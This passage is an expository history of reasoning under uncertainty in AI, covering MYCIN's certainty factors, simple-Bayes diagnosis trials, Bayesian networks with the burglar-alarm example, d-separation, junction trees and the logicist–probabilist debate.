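Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent given the hypothesis, and also conditionally independent given its negation. MYCIN's designers had wanted each rule to work in the same way whatever else the program knew, and Heckerman showed that this modularity amounts to conditional independence. (Heuristic arguments also start from a presumption of independence, but state it openly.)

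When there are more than two possible diseases, requiring findings to be independent given the negation of a disease is stronger than any assumption in simple Bayes. Suppose three diseases, A, B and C, are equally common, and two findings are conditionally independent given each disease. Each finding has a probability of 0.5 in patients with A, 0.9 with B and 0.1 with C. Patients without A have either B or C, and among them the findings tend to occur together. Each finding has a probability of 0.5 in this group, but both occur with probability (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41, compared with 0.25 if they were independent.

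Neither finding alone changes the probability of A, so each has a certainty factor of zero for A, and their combined factor is also zero. Yet a patient with both findings probably has B, and the probability of A falls from 0.33 to 0.23. Simple Bayes gets this right because it compares the three diseases directly. MYCIN's knowledge base contained sets of more than two competing hypotheses, so certainty factors, which were meant to improve on simple Bayes, could give wrong answers even where the assumptions of simple Bayes held.

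Chains of rules require independence too. If A supports B and B supports C, multiplying the factors assumes that A gives no further evidence about C once B is known to be true or false. According to the published abstract, the network of rules must also be a tree, with no two routes from the same evidence to the same conclusion. MYCIN's network was not a tree, and Heckerman stresses that real applications rarely satisfy the assumptions.

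### Numbers on rules and numbers on states of the world

Pearl's *Uncertainty in AI Systems* distinguishes extensional from intensional systems, and Dechter (2011) summarizes the distinction in *Probabilistic Reasoning; Network-based reasoning*, lecture slides that follow Pearl's book. In an extensional system, such as MYCIN, uncertainty is a number attached to a statement or rule, and a program calculates the number for a compound statement from the numbers for its parts. In an intensional system, probabilities belong to sets of possible states of the world, and the probability of a compound statement depends on how these sets overlap. If two conditions each have a factor of 0.5 but can never occur together, an extensional system that takes the smaller factor still gives 0.5 for both at once, while an intensional system gives a probability of zero.

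The two kinds of system also give rules different meanings. In an extensional system, "if A then B, with factor m" lets the program change its belief in B whenever A becomes more credible. Heckerman credits Pearl with separating two assumptions behind this. Locality means that the rule applies whatever else the program knows, and detachment means that it applies however the program came to believe A. Both assumptions are correct for logical rules. If two lines are parallel, they do not meet, however anyone found out that they were parallel. Uncertain evidence often violates these assumptions, as in the Chernobyl reports, or when confirming one cause of a symptom makes another less likely.

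In an intensional system, the corresponding statement is P(B | A) = m. As with the young bird, it stops applying when the program receives another fact, unless someone has established that the fact is irrelevant to B once A is known. This is safer but slower, because the program must check all its other information for relevance before using the statement, whereas an extensional program can apply a rule as soon as its condition is met.

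MYCIN's certainty factors also required experts to judge how strongly evidence supported a hypothesis, but Heckerman reports that physicians prefer to judge in the opposite direction, estimating how often a disease causes a symptom. That frequency is fairly stable, whereas the probability of the disease given the symptom changes whenever the disease, or another with the same symptom, becomes more common.

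Other researchers proposed different calculi. Dempster-Shafer theory represents ignorance by an interval of possible probabilities (Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat, 1992, *Understanding Evidential Reasoning*). But Pearl, in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, found that the usual way of writing if-then rules in the theory led to counterintuitive conclusions. Fuzzy logic deals with vague terms. It measures, for example, the degree to which an earlier dose of a drug was "adequate".

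### MYCIN and the specialists

Despite these faults, MYCIN gave good advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested it on ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student) prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged these prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

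| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better | Cases (of 10) accepted by most evaluators | Cases (of 10) in which the drugs missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
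| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist received 50, a difference too small to mean much with ten cases. The result does support the claim that MYCIN performed about as well as the Stanford specialists on this task.

It is much weaker evidence for certainty factors. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper ran the same ten cases after rounding every factor in MYCIN's rules to coarser scales. Buchanan and Shortliffe report that with only six values (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1), the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended therapy in none. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases, but the therapy changed in only three.

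MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, and a single rule often settled a conclusion, so the program rarely needed the combining rule outside a few key questions. One antibiotic also works against many organisms, so a wrong list of organisms could still lead to the right drug. Yu and colleagues attribute MYCIN's performance mainly to its detailed, current medical knowledge and its systematic use of that knowledge. However, rounding does not test for double counting, because every run used the same combining rule.

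The method could have done worse on a task that depended more on the numbers. Barclay Adams analysed its assumptions in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), and Buchanan and Shortliffe concede that it might have failed if MYCIN had needed to name a single best diagnosis. This is because a certainty factor measures a change in probability. Under the original definition, a finding that raises the probability of one infection from 0.8 to 0.9 has a factor of 0.5. If the same finding raises the probability of a second infection from 0.2 to 0.7, its factor for that infection is 0.625. A program that picked the largest factor would choose the second infection, even though the first is more probable.

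### Simple Bayes and abdominal pain

The method that MYCIN's designers had rejected also did well, on a narrower problem. Simple Bayes gives each disease a score:

P(disease) × P(first finding | disease) × P(second finding | disease) × …

Dividing each disease's score by the sum of all the diseases' scores gives its probability. For seven diseases and thirty yes/no findings, this method requires only 216 numbers.

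In 1971 Tim de Dombal and colleagues tested a program of this kind on 304 patients who came to a surgical unit in Leeds with acute abdominal pain. They entered the findings that a registrar, a mid-ranking hospital doctor, had recorded on first seeing the patient, and kept the program's answer from the clinical team. Its most probable diagnosis matched the final one in 279 cases, or 91.8 percent. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242 cases, or 79.6 percent, often after the symptoms had had several more hours to become clearer. The doctors diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients whose pain turned out to have no specific cause, and the program in six. The program's errors include eight patients whose conditions were not on its list, and two for whom the doctors could not agree on the findings.

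Abdominal symptoms are unlikely to be exactly independent given the disease. But to score well in such a trial, a program only has to rank the right disease first, and double counting can leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose two diseases are equally common and the findings, counted once, give one of them a probability of 60 percent. A program that counts every finding three times will give that disease a probability of 77 percent, which is overconfident but leads to the same diagnosis. The ranking can change when the program overcounts the evidence for one disease more than the evidence for another.

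Hasman (1999), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, explains that de Dombal's group took the probabilities for its program from patient records, and that the program performed significantly worse when they substituted clinicians' estimates. This supports McCarthy and Hayes's doubt that people have the necessary numbers, and is a problem for the reply that experts can state their degrees of belief. But the conditional independence assumption had made the table of probabilities small enough to fill from hospital records.

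Later trials gave conflicting results. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, studied 16,737 patients at eight centres before and after the centres introduced such a system, and Hasman reports that diagnostic accuracy rose from 45 to 65 percent. Some of the gain may have come from the structured form doctors used to record their findings, which appeared to improve their diagnoses on its own. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested two programs on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. One was right in 48 to 59 percent of cases and the other in 56 to 62 percent, while the doctors were right in 65 percent. Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

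All these programs relied on Bayes' formula, so the formula alone cannot explain why one did so well in Leeds and others so poorly in Scotland. Hasman points to the difficulty of moving such a system between hospitals. They receive different mixtures of patients, which changes how common each disease is, and their doctors may use the same word for different findings. A table of probabilities from one hospital can therefore be wrong at another.

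## Bayesian networks, 1982 to 1990

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought that expert systems did not need a special arithmetic like MYCIN's. In *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982), he complained that many AI researchers had accepted a "myth" that a respectable model of inexact reasoning must distort or ignore some principles of probability. Over the next eight years, Pearl, his students and several statisticians developed the Bayesian network. To build one, a designer draws a graph showing which variables depend directly on which others, then fills in a small table of probabilities for each variable.

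Pearl and Russell's handbook article *Bayesian Networks* traces such graphs back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who was drawing them in the 1920s. AI researchers began using them as knowledge bases and developed algorithms that could answer questions from them.

### The graph and its tables

A Bayesian network has a node for each variable and arrows between some of the nodes. If an arrow runs from X to Y, X is a parent of Y. The arrows may not form a cycle, so nobody can follow them from a variable back to itself. Each variable has a table with the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete set of values is the product of one entry from each table:

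P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1 | parents of X1) × P(x2 | parents of X2) × … × P(xn | parents of Xn)

This formula comes from the chain rule, which holds for every distribution and for any order of the variables:

P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × P(x3 | x1, x2) × … × P(xn | x1, …, xn−1)

The chain rule alone doesn't reduce the number of probabilities to specify, because the last factor requires one for every combination of the earlier variables' values. But Xi is often conditionally independent of most earlier variables given a few of them. If the designer makes those few the parents of Xi, the others can be removed from the condition, and the chain rule simplifies to the shorter product.

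Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, explained how to build a Bayesian network without starting from a joint distribution. The expert adds variables one at a time and judges which earlier variables, called parents, directly influence each new one, and how strongly. The expert records these strengths in a table that gives the new variable's probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. If the probabilities for each combination add up to 1, the tables together define exactly one joint distribution, so the expert's separate judgments cannot contradict each other or leave the probability of any outcome undetermined.

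Other ways of putting numbers on a graph lack this guarantee. Suppose an expert estimates a 0.9 probability that the two values differ for each pair of three yes/no variables. Each estimate is possible on its own, but no distribution fits all three. At most two of the three pairs can differ in any one case, so the three probabilities cannot add up to more than 2.

The order in which the expert adds the variables affects the size of the network. Pearl imagines a detector that responds if any of several coins lands heads. With ten coins, an expert who starts with the coins needs ten arrows, one from each coin to the detector. An expert who starts with the detector needs 55, because each coin then depends on the detector and on all the coins before it. Pearl advises putting causes before effects, and he suggests that people agree so well about what influences what because they all use this order.

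### The burglar alarm

The standard example comes from *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (Kim and Pearl, 1983). A neighbour telephones Mr. Holmes at work to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is sounding. On the way home, Holmes hears a radio report of an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm. *Probabilistic Reasoning*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook (2003), uses a version with two neighbours. John nearly always calls when he hears the alarm, but sometimes mistakes a ringing telephone for it. Mary likes loud music and sometimes misses the alarm. In the network, burglary and earthquake are the parents of the alarm, and the alarm is the only parent of each call.

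| Variable | Parents' values | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | (no parents) | 0.001 |
| Earthquake | (no parents) | 0.002 |
| Alarm | burglary and earthquake | 0.95 |
| Alarm | burglary only | 0.94 |
| Alarm | earthquake only | 0.29 |
| Alarm | neither | 0.001 |
| John calls | alarm | 0.90 |
| John calls | no alarm | 0.05 |
| Mary calls | alarm | 0.70 |
| Mary calls | no alarm | 0.01 |

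These ten numbers replace the 31 needed for an unrestricted joint table over five yes/no variables. For example, the probability that the alarm sounds and both neighbours call, with no burglary and no earthquake, is 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.001 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 0.0006.

Suppose both neighbours call. If there is a burglary, the alarm sounds with probability 0.94, and both call with probability 0.59. Multiplying 0.59 by the 0.001 probability of a burglary gives 0.00059. If there is no burglary, the alarm sounds with probability 0.0016, and the probability that there is no burglary and both call is 0.00149. About a third of this comes from days when both call although the alarm is silent. The probability of a burglary is therefore 0.00059 / (0.00059 + 0.00149), or about 0.28. A call from John alone would give only 0.016, because he calls on one in twenty days when the alarm is silent.

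Russell and Norvig also add the variables in worse orders. If the calls are added first, then the alarm, then the two causes, the network needs 13 numbers. One is the probability of an earthquake given that the alarm sounded and there was a burglary, which few people could estimate. Another order needs all 31. Each of these networks can represent the same joint distribution, but the worse ones do not show all of its independences.

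### Explaining away

If Holmes knows for certain that the alarm sounded, the probability of a burglary is 0.37. When he then learns of the earthquake, it falls to

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.29) ≈ 0.003

which is close to the 0.001 he would have assumed on an ordinary day. Earthquakes do not deter burglars. But the earthquake is a good enough reason for the alarm to have sounded, so the alarm is now hardly any evidence of a burglary. Kim and Pearl wrote that the radio report "explains away" the alarm, and the name has stuck.

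Pearl and Russell consider this pattern especially hard to reproduce in a rule-based system. Suppose a program has the rules "an earthquake suggests that the alarm will sound" and "an alarm suggests a burglary". If it chains them, news of an earthquake makes it more confident that there was a burglary. The designer could add "unless there has been an earthquake" to the second rule, as Reiter and Criscuolo did for penguins, but would then have to add an exception for every other harmless cause. In the network, the retraction follows from the ten numbers in the tables. Pearl called this interaction between causes nonmonotonic.

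A Bayesian network works because its arrows describe the world rather than the steps of an argument. MYCIN's rules ran from evidence to hypothesis, the direction of inference. An arrow from burglary to alarm represents a causal connection, and a program can use it to predict the alarm from the burglary or infer the burglary from the alarm. Pearl later told the website Edge that the idea was to model the domain rather than the procedures applied to it.

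### d-separation

A network usually implies more independences than the designer had in mind when choosing the parents. A program can find them from the arrows alone, with a test called d-separation. The test considers the paths between two variables, where a path may follow arrows in either direction. A path can go through a variable in the middle in three ways, and the alarm network contains all of them:

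| Pattern | If the alarm's state is unknown | If the alarm is known to have sounded |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: burglary → alarm → John calls | A burglary raises the probability of John's call from 0.05 to 0.85 | It stays at 0.90 |
| Fork: John calls ← alarm → Mary calls | John's call raises the probability of Mary's from 0.012 to 0.040 | It stays at 0.70 |
| Collider: burglary → alarm ← earthquake | An earthquake leaves the probability of burglary at 0.001 | It falls from 0.37 to 0.003 |

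In a chain or a fork, knowing the middle variable blocks the path. A collider instead blocks the path until someone learns the value of the middle variable or of one of its descendants, the variables reached from it by following the arrows. If Holmes knows only that both neighbours called, the radio report still lowers the probability of a burglary, from 0.28 to 0.003.

A set of known variables Z blocks a path if it blocks at least one point on it. Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them.

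Pearl and Russell's other example shows why every path matters. The season affects whether a sprinkler is on and whether it rains. Either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Two paths connect the sprinkler to the rain, one with a fork at the season and the other with a collider at the wet pavement. If someone knows only the season, both paths are blocked, and learning whether the sprinkler is on doesn't change the probability of rain. If that person also slips, the path through the wet pavement opens, because slipperiness is a descendant of wetness. Finding the sprinkler on then makes rain less likely.

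In *d-Separation*, Geiger, Verma and Pearl (1989) state the theorem that justifies the test. If Z d-separates X from Y, then X and Y are conditionally independent given Z in every distribution that has the network's product form; otherwise, they are dependent given Z in at least one such distribution. So no test that uses only the graph can find more independences without sometimes being wrong. In *On the Logic of Causal Models*, Geiger and Pearl (1988) prove that for each graph, at least one distribution has exactly the independences the graph displays.

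Particular numbers can still produce independences that the graph does not imply. Suppose a bell rings when two fair coins match. The first coin alone gives no information about the bell, although an arrow connects them. If the second coin instead has a 0.51 chance of heads, the bell rings with probability 0.51 when the first coin shows heads and 0.49 when it shows tails, so the bell now depends on the first coin. Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proved that table entries drawn at random from any smooth distribution have zero probability of producing such an additional independence.

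These coincidences do occur in systems with exact rules, like the bell, and then there may be no directed graph that shows all the independences. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989) accept this in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* and require only that a graph show no false independence and contain no unnecessary arrow.

The test also saves work. Geiger and colleagues gave an algorithm for it whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of arrows, and the same algorithm can find which tables a question depends on. A program can calculate how likely John is to call after a burglary without Mary's table or the probability of a burglary, so a designer interested only in that question need not ask the expert for either.

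### Reasoning about relevance without numbers

d-separation uses no probabilities, and Pearl and Azaria Paz asked what rules such reasoning obeys in general. Their answer was a short list of axioms about when one piece of information is irrelevant to another. In each axiom, "irrelevant" means irrelevant to someone who already has certain background knowledge:

- **Symmetry:** if Y is irrelevant to X, X is irrelevant to Y.
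- **Decomposition:** if Y and W together are irrelevant to X, so is each of them alone.
- **Weak union:** if Y and W together are irrelevant to X, learning W does not make Y relevant.
- **Contraction:** if Y is irrelevant to X, and W is irrelevant to X for someone who has learned Y, then Y and W together were irrelevant from the start.
- **Intersection:** if Y is irrelevant to X for someone who knows W, and W is irrelevant to X for someone who knows Y, then Y and W together are irrelevant to X.

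The first four hold in every probability distribution, and the statistician Philip Dawid had proposed them earlier. The fifth can fail if some combinations of values are impossible. For example, if two thermometers always agree, someone who has read one learns nothing more from the other, yet together they are relevant to whether the pond will freeze.

Paths in a graph obey all five axioms if "irrelevant" means "blocked", so Pearl and Paz called any system that obeys them a graphoid. Pearl and colleagues report that the first four also hold for other notions of relevance, such as partial correlation. Pearl and Paz conjectured that these four implied every general law of conditional independence, but Milan Studený refuted this. In a Bayesian network, though, applying the four axioms to the designer's judgment about each variable's parents yields exactly the independences that d-separation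 finds.

A program can use the axioms to determine what it may safely ignore. MYCIN treated everything outside a rule as irrelevant without checking. A program with a network can check first, and the check doesn't depend on how accurate the probabilities are. Pearl thought this matched human judgment, since people hesitate to give a probability but readily say whether two things are related. A network preserves those qualitative judgments even if someone fills in the probability tables carelessly. Pearl offered his claim about people as an observation and did not test it in the paper.

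### Message passing

A program can answer any question about a network by adding up products, as in the burglary calculation, but each additional unobserved yes/no variable can double the number of products. Pearl looked for a method that used only local steps, and imagined giving each variable a simple processor that exchanged messages only with its neighbours in the graph. He thought that people might read text or recognize scenes in a similar way.

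A disease and its symptom each make the other more probable, so if two processors kept sending each other their latest beliefs, circular reasoning could push both towards certainty without any new evidence. Pearl avoided this by storing two lists of numbers for each variable and leaving out of each message whatever the receiving neighbour had contributed. One list contains the probabilities of the variable's values given the evidence that arrives through its parents. The other contains the probability of the evidence below the variable, given each of its values. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and rescaling the result to add up to 1 gives the current belief.

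Pearl's 1986 paper illustrates this with a murder trial. One of three suspects is the killer, and the police have found fingerprints on the weapon. The other testimony gives the suspects probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The killer was the last person to hold the weapon with probability 0.8, and each of the other two was with probability 0.1. The calculation has four steps:

1. The message from "killer" to "last holder" gives suspect 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.66 of having held the weapon last. The others get 0.17 each.
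2. A laboratory compares the prints with each suspect's and reports 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 as the strengths of the matches. Multiplying and rescaling changes the probabilities for the last holder to 0.74, 0.14 and 0.12.
3. The message back to "killer" contains the strength of the report if each suspect is guilty. For suspect 1 it is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.75, and for the others 0.61 and 0.54.
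4. Multiplying these by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and rescaling gives the probabilities of guilt as 0.84, 0.085 and 0.076.

If the "killer" processor now sent its updated belief of 0.84 back down as though it were new evidence, the probability that suspect 1 held the weapon last would wrongly rise from 0.74 to 0.76. The rule about leaving out the receiver's contribution prevents this.

It is easy to count the same evidence twice. Pearl next gives suspect 1 an alibi that is ten times as probable if he is innocent as if he is guilty. Under the message rules, the three suspects' probabilities of guilt become 0.34, 0.35 and 0.31. The paper prints 0.40, 0.33 and 0.26, the result of counting the fingerprint report twice.

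In a tree, where every variable has at most one parent, the messages settle after a single pass through the network. With all processors working in parallel, this takes time proportional to the longest path. Kim and Pearl extended the method to variables with several parents, provided the graph is singly connected, which means that no two variables have more than one path between them. The alarm network meets this condition.

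### Graphs with loops

In the sprinkler network, the season can affect the pavement by two routes. If processors ignored this, they would treat two messages as independent even though they had a common origin, like the three Chernobyl reports that came from one telephone interview. Pearl warned that messages might circulate indefinitely without producing the right answer. A contributor to the *Discussion of the Paper by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter* (1988) was more hopeful about passing messages around long loops, and researchers took up the idea seriously in the 1990s.

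One exact remedy, which Pearl called conditioning, is to reason by cases. The program sets the season to spring, which blocks the path through that variable, and runs the message-passing method. It repeats this for the other three seasons and averages the answers, weighting each by the probability of that season given the evidence. Each variable the program has to fix multiplies the number of cases, so ten yes/no variables require 1,024 runs. Suermondt and Cooper (1990), in *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets*, proved that choosing the best set of variables to fix is NP-hard and gave a fast method for finding a reasonably small set.

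The more widely used remedy comes from two statisticians, Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988), in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures*. They group the variables into overlapping clusters that form a tree, now usually called a junction tree, and pass messages between clusters. Lauritzen (2003), in *Local computation in junction trees*, sets out the construction, which for the sprinkler network goes as follows:

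1. Link any two variables that have a child in common, and drop the arrowheads. Here this adds a link between sprinkler and rain.
2. Add links until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it. The loop from season to sprinkler to wet pavement to rain already has one, the link from step 1.
3. Form the largest possible clusters in which every variable has a link to every other. These are {season, sprinkler, rain}, {sprinkler, rain, wet} and {wet, slippery}.
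4. Connect the clusters in a tree so that any variable in two of them is also in every cluster between them. Here the tree is a chain, in the order just given.
5. Multiply each of the network's original tables into a cluster that contains all its variables, and pass messages along the tree in both directions.

A message is a table over the variables that two neighbouring clusters share. The first cluster sums its entries over the four seasons and sends four numbers, one for each combination of sprinkler and rain. This single message replaces the two routes from the season to the pavement and includes the dependence between sprinkler and rain, so nothing gets counted twice. Once messages have gone both ways, each cluster has the exact joint probabilities of its variables given the evidence.

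The amount of computation depends on the size of the largest cluster. A cluster of 20 yes/no variables has a table with about a million entries, and a cluster of 40 has a table with about a trillion. Shafer and Shenoy (1990), in *Probability Propagation*, call the general approach local computation, because each step involves only a few variables. They point out that Cannings, Thompson and Skolnick, who worked on genetics, already had an algorithm of this kind.

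Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, also published in 1988, brought the graphs, the independence theory and the message-passing algorithms into one book. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Stuart Russell, who compares Pearl's networks with George Boole's work on logic. In Russell's view, the networks gave probability models with many variables "a syntax and a calculus".

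### The complexity of inference

Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that exact inference is NP-hard, so no exact method can be fast on every network unless P = NP. Inference is this hard because a network can encode any formula of propositional logic. Each proposition in the formula becomes a node that is true with probability 0.5, and each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a node whose table copies the corresponding truth table. The probability that the last node is true is then the fraction of truth assignments that satisfy the formula. Deciding whether this probability is above zero is the NP-complete satisfiability problem. Calculating it exactly amounts to counting the solutions, which Russell and Norvig describe as strictly harder.

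Bayesian networks had no advantage over default logic in the worst case. Seinosuke Toda published a theorem in 1991 which implies that a program that could count solutions instantly could also solve, in polynomial time, any problem at the level of the polynomial hierarchy where Gottlob placed default reasoning. The practical difference is that a designer who has built a junction tree can tell from the size of its clusters how long inference will take.

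Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the probability of one variable, given evidence about others, is also NP-hard for any guaranteed error bound below 0.5. A program can guarantee an error of at most 0.5 by always answering 0.5. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* discusses their result together with Cooper's.

Evidence makes approximation hard. Without it, a program can simulate the network many times, sampling causes before their effects, and count how often an event occurs. With evidence, the simplest version of this method discards every simulated case that does not match the evidence. In the alarm network, both neighbours call in about two of every thousand cases, so 1,000 simulations leave roughly two for estimating the probability of a burglary. The fraction kept shrinks exponentially as the number of observed variables grows.

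### Fewer numbers, but a graph to get right

Bayesian networks largely overcome the objection that probabilistic reasoning needs too many numbers. Russell and Norvig consider thirty yes/no variables with five parents each. The network's probability tables contain 960 numbers, while the full joint distribution needs more than a billion. If the number of parents per variable has a fixed limit, the total grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

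Designers can often shrink the tables further. If a fever has ten possible causes, its table has 1,024 rows. But if each cause would produce a fever on its own unless something prevents it, and the preventing factors are independent of each other, ten numbers are enough, one for each cause. For example, if a cold fails to cause a fever 60 percent of the time and flu fails 20 percent of the time, a patient with only these two has no fever with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Researchers call this pattern a noisy-OR, and Pearl expected a few such patterns to cover most cases.

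Someone still has to supply hundreds of numbers for a network of this size, so McCarthy and Hayes's 1969 objection still partly applies. But each number now concerns one variable and its direct causes, so an expert can judge it, or estimate it from records, far more easily than a row of the joint probability table.

The graph also has to come from an expert or be learned from data, with methods that researchers developed mainly in the 1990s. An unnecessary arrow only makes a table larger, since the entries can show that the parent makes no difference, but leaving out an arrow assumes that one variable does not depend directly on another, which may be false.

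Leaving out an arrow sometimes matters little. Russell and Norvig mention that John and Mary might not call after an earthquake, because they would assume that it had set off the alarm. The network has no arrow from earthquake to either call. If the neighbours called no more often after an earthquake than on a quiet day, the probability of a burglary given both calls would be 0.34 instead of 0.28, so a designer might reasonably leave the network as it is.

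The missing arrow between the two calls is more dangerous. Without it, the network implies that John and Mary do not confer. If Mary calls when, and only when, John tells her to, her call adds nothing to his, and the correct probability is 0.016. The network's answer of 0.28 is about 17 times the correct value because it counts one piece of evidence twice, as MYCIN's arithmetic could.

The assumption is at least easier to find in a network than it was in MYCIN, whose rules did not record it. Anyone who knows the neighbours can see that the graph has no arrow between their calls and can object. Adding an arrow from John's call to Mary's fixes this, and it expands Mary's table from two numbers to four without changing the other tables. But the inference algorithms take the graph as given, so the program will keep returning 0.28 until someone objects or compares the network with records of actual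 calls.

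## The dispute between logicists and probabilists, 1985 to 1993

In 1985 researchers held the first workshop on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which later became an annual conference. Peter Cheeseman, then at the research institute SRI International, contributed *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning* (1985), which argues that fuzzy logic uses the same representation as probability and makes more assumptions wherever the two calculi differ. His *In Defense of Probability* (1985) goes further and claims that AI needs no other method for handling uncertainty.

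The journal *Computational Intelligence* then printed two provocative articles with replies. Drew McDermott, a leading logicist, turned against logicism in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). Cheeseman argued again for probability in *An Inquiry into Computer Understanding* (1988). David Israel replied to both in *On McDermott's First Critique* (1987) and *On Cheeseman* (1988).

### Where the numbers come from

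The main objection to probability was still the one McCarthy and Hayes had raised in 1969, that nobody has the numbers it requires. Cheeseman blamed this objection on the habit of defining a probability as a frequency, which requires earlier cases to count. Like Henrion and colleagues, he defined it as a degree of belief given the available evidence. Suppose someone knows that a die is loaded but not which face it favours. For that person, the probability of a six is 1/6, as it is for a fair die, but a long record of throws should change the number for the loaded die and not for the fair one.

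Cheeseman used this definition to answer a puzzle from the MYCIN project. An expert who believed in *Streptococcus* to degree 0.7 after three findings was uneasy that this implied the same findings supported the opposite conclusion to degree 0.3. MYCIN's designers took this as a reason to keep evidence for and against a hypothesis apart. Cheeseman replied that they had ignored the probability of *Streptococcus* before the findings. If it causes 1 percent of infections, the findings raise its probability from 0.01 to 0.7 and lower the combined probability of all other causes from 0.99 to 0.3, so they are strong evidence for *Streptococcus*.

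A few known probabilities still leave most of a joint distribution undetermined. Cheeseman proposed filling in the rest by maximum entropy, which chooses the distribution that fits the available information and assumes the least beyond it. He described conditional independence as the most common form of this rule, and as the only consistent assumption for someone who knows nothing about possible interactions. One of his principles for a reasoning program was to treat two events with no known causal connection as independent. Christiano, Neyman and Xu's presumption of independence is nearly the same rule. Cheeseman's principle is also a default in the logicists' sense, because the program stops assuming that two events are independent when it learns of a connection between them. Cheeseman saw this as an advantage, because a failed prediction would reveal that some information was missing.

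Ignorance alone does not always determine a probability, as an example of Cheeseman's shows. Someone who knows only that a ship is in the Atlantic could assign equal probability to every square mile or to every latitude. These choices give different results because some latitudes cross more ocean than others. Cheeseman would use equal areas, unless he knew that the ship had been ordered to a particular latitude but not which one. He concluded that nothing can replace a careful analysis of each problem. This is sensible advice, but it means that the probabilities depend partly on background knowledge about ships and oceans, the sort of knowledge the logicists wanted to write down.

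Cheeseman trusted experts less than many probabilists did. He had seen experts give one estimate and later a completely different one, and he preferred to learn probabilities from data, as de Dombal's group had done in Leeds.

He also relied on a theorem of the physicist Richard Cox. The theorem assumes that a single real number measures how plausible a statement is, and that the ends of the scale agree with logic. It also assumes that a statement's negation becomes less plausible as the statement becomes more so, and that the order of the evidence makes no difference. Given these and a few similar conditions, the numbers must obey the laws of probability. But a logicist could reject the first assumption, since default logic attaches no number to a belief. Davis, in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, objects that such theorems prove only that some probabilistic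 model exists, and that model may not be useful.

### The Yale shooting problem and McDermott's critique

McDermott and his Yale colleague Steve Hanks produced the result that most shook the logicists. In their 1986 paper, *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, a man is alive while someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots him. The only default is that facts persist through an event unless something abnormal happens. People expect the gun to stay loaded during the wait and the man to die, which involves one abnormality, the shot ending his life. But if the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait, the man survives, and this also involves just one abnormality. Circumscription therefore has two minimal models and default logic has two extensions, so a sceptical reasoner cannot conclude that the man dies. People prefer the expected outcome because they assume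 normality in order of time, starting with the earliest event. Hanks and McDermott saw no way to express this preference in any of the three logics of 1980. Newer versions of circumscription could express it, but Hanks and McDermott argued that the preference would then be the real theory of reasoning and the logical axiom only a decoration. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, points out that they had put McCarthy's abnormality axioms into default logic and never tested Reiter's own default for persistence. Most researchers nevertheless came to doubt that default logic could solve the frame problem.

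McDermott's *A Critique of Pure Reason* extended the attack from these logics to the whole logicist programme. Writing knowledge down as axioms, separately from the program that reasons with it, makes sense if much of the reasoning is deduction, but McDermott no longer thought it was. Someone who sees an empty soda cup and infers how it got there is not only deducing, and people rarely prove that their plans will work.

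McCarthy drafted two sets of comments in 1986. In *Logic in AI*, he says that he never expected the logical approach to be easy and is not discouraged. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, he grants that the inference from the soda cup takes more than deduction but insists that deduction is essential to it. He also reports that his group had already produced two formalisms that solved the shooting problem by giving earlier events priority. He is more cautious about such priorities in *Logic in AI*, because people sometimes reason about the past from the present. For example, someone who finds the man alive after the shot should infer that the gun was not loaded.

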